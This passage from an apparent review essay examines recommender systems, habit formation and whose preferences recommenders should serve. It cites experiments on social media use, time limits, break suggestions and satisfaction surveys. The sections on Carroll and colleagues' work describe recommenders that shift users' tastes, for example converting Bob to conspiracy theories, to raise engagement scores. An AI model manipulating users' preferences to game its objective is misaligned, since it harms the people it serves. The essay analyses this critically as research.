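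Moreishness here is a property of the content and doesn't grow with use. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a field experiment with about 2,000 American adults that tested whether use itself leads to more use. An app on their phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. That group used the apps 56 minutes less per day than the others, a 39% drop. The paid group still used the apps 19 minutes less per day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. If today's use had no effect on tomorrow's, the gap should have closed as soon as the payments stopped.

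The researchers also let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits on each app. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which suggests they were not content with how much they used their phones.

Allcott and colleagues estimate from both results that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the direct effect of the limits, because in their model extra use today also increases use later. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade. Participants also vary widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than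 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

This is good evidence of habit formation but less direct evidence about recommendation, because the researchers changed how much people used whole apps rather than what the apps recommended. They reduced use, and increasing it may not have the opposite effect. They also measured time rather than enjoyment, so the lasting drop in use could mean that people felt less drawn to the apps or only that they had formed new routines. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

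The 2026 brief points out that habit formation isn't harmful in itself, because it can also reflect learning. Someone who listens to more opera every year, for example, has formed a habit. The evidence of a problem is that people wanted help cutting down.

### Whose preferences should count?

When a service changes its users' tastes, its designers have to decide which tastes it should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing them to him scores −100 at first, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which he rates each one +100.

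**Present preferences.** The simplest answer is to judge each recommendation by the person's tastes when they receive it, since they are the one experiencing it. Systems that add up clicks over time effectively do this. But a planner that looks three recommendations ahead will convert Bob, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 0. Limiting the planner to one step ahead would remove that incentive, but it would still have an incentive to recommend clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

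One option is to rely on the preferences people have after exposure, since people often judge an experience better once they know it. A listener who has learned to follow jazz, for example, is a better judge of jazz than a beginner. But the recommender can then shape the preferences used to judge it. If only Bob's final opinion counts, a single recommendation is enough to make converting him to conspiracy theories the best policy. One reply is to trust later preferences only when the person reached them by learning and was free to stop. That seems right, but it needs a separate test of which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could apply to a case of welcome influence. If the recommendations were for opera instead of conspiracy theories, many people in Bob's position would be glad that someone had persisted.

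Recommenders could aim for the **preferences the person would endorse on reflection**. Kleinberg and colleagues take this position, siding with the reflective part of the user. It explains why a person might thank the host for removing the chips. But nobody can observe these preferences directly, so designers may end up substituting their own. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have changed her mind for good reasons.

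A partial answer is to let people set rules for themselves in advance and revise them after a delay. The time limits in the addiction experiment worked this way, and changes took effect the next day. The 2026 brief applies the same idea to product design, calling a feature addictive if people would reject it in advance but use it in the moment. The distinction also matters legally. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

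Even a sincere ambition can be a poor guide to what someone would enjoy. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man most wants to be a poet but would hate the life, so an assistant that helped him become one would make him miserable.

A recommender can aim for the preferences users would have formed without it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) approximate these in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* by simulating how tastes would change under random recommendations. They then train a recommender on three scores for the items a user chooses: one based on current tastes, one on starting tastes, and one on these "natural" tastes.

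| Simulated recommender | Judged by current tastes | Judged by starting tastes | Judged by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary planner got the highest engagement by shifting users towards tastes that favoured its choices. Judged by the users' original tastes, those choices had slightly negative value. The third system, which was trained on all three scores, got about 30% less engagement. It did well on the other two scores, as expected, because it was trained on them. Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation so that a planner would benefit from shifting tastes. Their simulated users drift towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, and Curmei and colleagues object that they don't discuss whether real users of recommenders behave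 this way.

The deeper objection is that the tastes someone would have had otherwise aren't special. A listener who would never have found folk music isn't wronged by discovering it. Random recommendations also aren't the same as having no recommender, since people would still find music through friends and the radio. Carroll and colleagues reply that a large departure from natural tastes is a reason to look more closely, though it isn't necessarily bad.

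In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues also consider a rule that avoids choosing between these positions. The service may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would like the result at least as much as the service doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it can also rule out nearly every action. They conclude that each of the eight objectives they compare either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

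The disagreement matters much more for sensitization than for satiation. Giving a listener a break from an overplayed song is likely to please them by any of these standards. But turning a jazz fan into a folk fan could be a success judged by their later tastes and still be a failure judged by the tastes they started with.

### Variety and its limits

Spacing is the best-supported remedy for satiation, but the evidence comes from the song experiments, which lasted minutes rather than months. The evidence for variety on real platforms is weaker, since companies report how much people watch, which doesn't show how much they enjoy it.

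*ConAlign* (2026) describes a system for the Chinese video app Kuaishou, designed to recover user interests that the usual training data had hidden. In a live test, the number of daily users rose by 0.069% (95% interval 0.01% to 0.13%), and the number of categories in which people regularly responded well rose by 0.097% (0.01% to 0.18%). Both effects are tiny, but the added variety didn't reduce the number of daily users.

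*NEXT* (2026) reports a test on a short-video platform with about 100 million users. Adding a new source of exploratory recommendations raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos people saw by 0.51%. The paper presents this as broader discovery, but the two increases are almost equal, so people may have watched slightly more with no more variety per hour.

A smaller study, *WatchLens* (2026), used 1,000 popular videos in five categories to compare suggesting videos from the category a person had just watched with suggesting videos equally from all five. People who got the mixture returned to the main feed more often but left the platform at about the same rate as the others. They might have returned to the feed because they disliked the suggestions or preferred to choose for themselves.

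People may also tire of novelty. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* defines saturation as the point at which more novelty stops helping a user. On Last.fm music data, one standard recommender performed steadily worse as its lists became more varied. On film ratings, performance mostly stayed flat as variety increased. Users with short histories reached saturation sooner.

However, no one in the study received these lists. The main measure was whether a list contained the item the person chose next. A list spread over many genres has fewer places for each one, so it will tend to miss that item more often, even if the person would have loved the list. Short histories also make prediction harder. The definition counts flat and erratic curves as saturation along with falling ones, so only a steady rise would have counted as evidence against saturation. The general idea is still plausible.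 In one of Galak and colleagues' experiments, students who put more variety into a playlist enjoyed it less.

### Suggested breaks

Many platforms let users schedule reminders to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, propose learning when to suggest one. They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, with visits to the service as the predator and the user's interest as the prey:

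$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = -\alpha\lambda + \beta z\lambda(1-p), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \gamma z(1-z) - \delta z\lambda(1-p).$$

Here $\lambda$ is how often the user visits, $z$ is their interest (between 0 and 1), and $p$ is the share of visits on which the service suggests a break instead of an item. Good recommendations raise visits at rate $\beta$, and visits otherwise decline at rate $\alpha$. Consumption uses up interest at rate $\delta$, and interest grows back at rate $\gamma$. The model therefore includes both habit formation and satiation.

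Setting both rates of change to zero gives the long-run frequency of visits:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\gamma}{\delta(1-p)}\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\beta(1-p)}\right).$$

If $\gamma = \delta$ and $\beta$ is five times $\alpha$, a service that never suggests breaks gets 0.8 visits per unit of time. Suggesting a break on 60% of visits raises this to 1.25, the highest possible rate. Breaks increase visits only if $\beta$ is more than twice $\alpha$, so they help the most engaging services.

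But only 40% of those visits now include an item, so the number of items the user sees falls from 0.8 to 0.5 per unit of time. The policy has increased engagement if the service counts visits, but reduced it if the service counts items seen. Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated users based on two real datasets, and it clearly beat short-sighted alternatives. The method is designed to increase long-term engagement, so even success with real people wouldn't show that they were more satisfied.

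A short-video platform's campaign to get people to stop watching late at night had the opposite effect. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied the campaign, which promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. A randomly chosen group of users was more likely to see these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the promotion ended.

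Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some people too little celebrity content, and that the recommender learned of their interest from their responses to the campaign and kept serving similar videos. That would explain the lasting effect, but the clips could also have created some of the interest through mere exposure. The platform could test this by stopping the recommender from learning from the campaign for half of the treated users. If use stayed high in that half, the campaign had changed the viewers as well as the recommender. Either way, an entertaining video is a poor way to suggest a break.

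### Controls and questions

The time limits in the addiction experiment are the best-tested remedy for use that people regret. They cut use by 16%, and people valued them. But the researchers guided participants in setting limits that matched their own goals, and participants usually couldn't override a limit immediately. According to the 2026 brief, most built-in phone tools allow immediate overrides, and few people use the limits platforms already offer. The brief suggests prompting users to set limits, or giving everyone a default limit they can change. Limits control how much time people spend, but they don't improve what the service recommends.

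Users can also try to steer recommendations through their behaviour, but this takes effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers someone who wants calm music while working but lets other music play for longer once it starts. An algorithm that maximizes listening time will favour the other music. In a simple version of the model, if the other music plays three times as long, the listener has to reject it more than two thirds of the time before recommending calm music produces more listening time. A "calm music only" button would save them this effort, provided it worked.

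The most direct remedy is to ask people whether they are satisfied. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe how Kuaishou does this. Kuaishou shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" below some videos, and viewers can answer yes, no or uncertain. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and under 2% of those who see it respond, so a million views produce fewer than 100 answers. A separate part of the recommendation model learns from these answers so that the much larger volume of clicks and watch time doesn't outweigh them. Li and colleagues report that this method consistently improved satisfaction measures in live tests.

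They also found that satisfied viewers watched and interacted more than usual, which they offer as evidence that the answers are valid. This is reassuring, but the question is most useful where answers and behaviour disagree, as when people watch a video to the end and wish they hadn't. The few viewers who respond may also differ from those who don't.

Another problem is that the question appears during a single video, so someone can be satisfied with each of 60 videos and still regret the evening. It also measures tastes after exposure, so a service that had shifted those tastes would get good answers. Asking the next day about the whole session would come closer to what people endorse on reflection. The question would have to be about the session in general, because the comic-strip readers were often wrong within half an hour about which strips they had liked.
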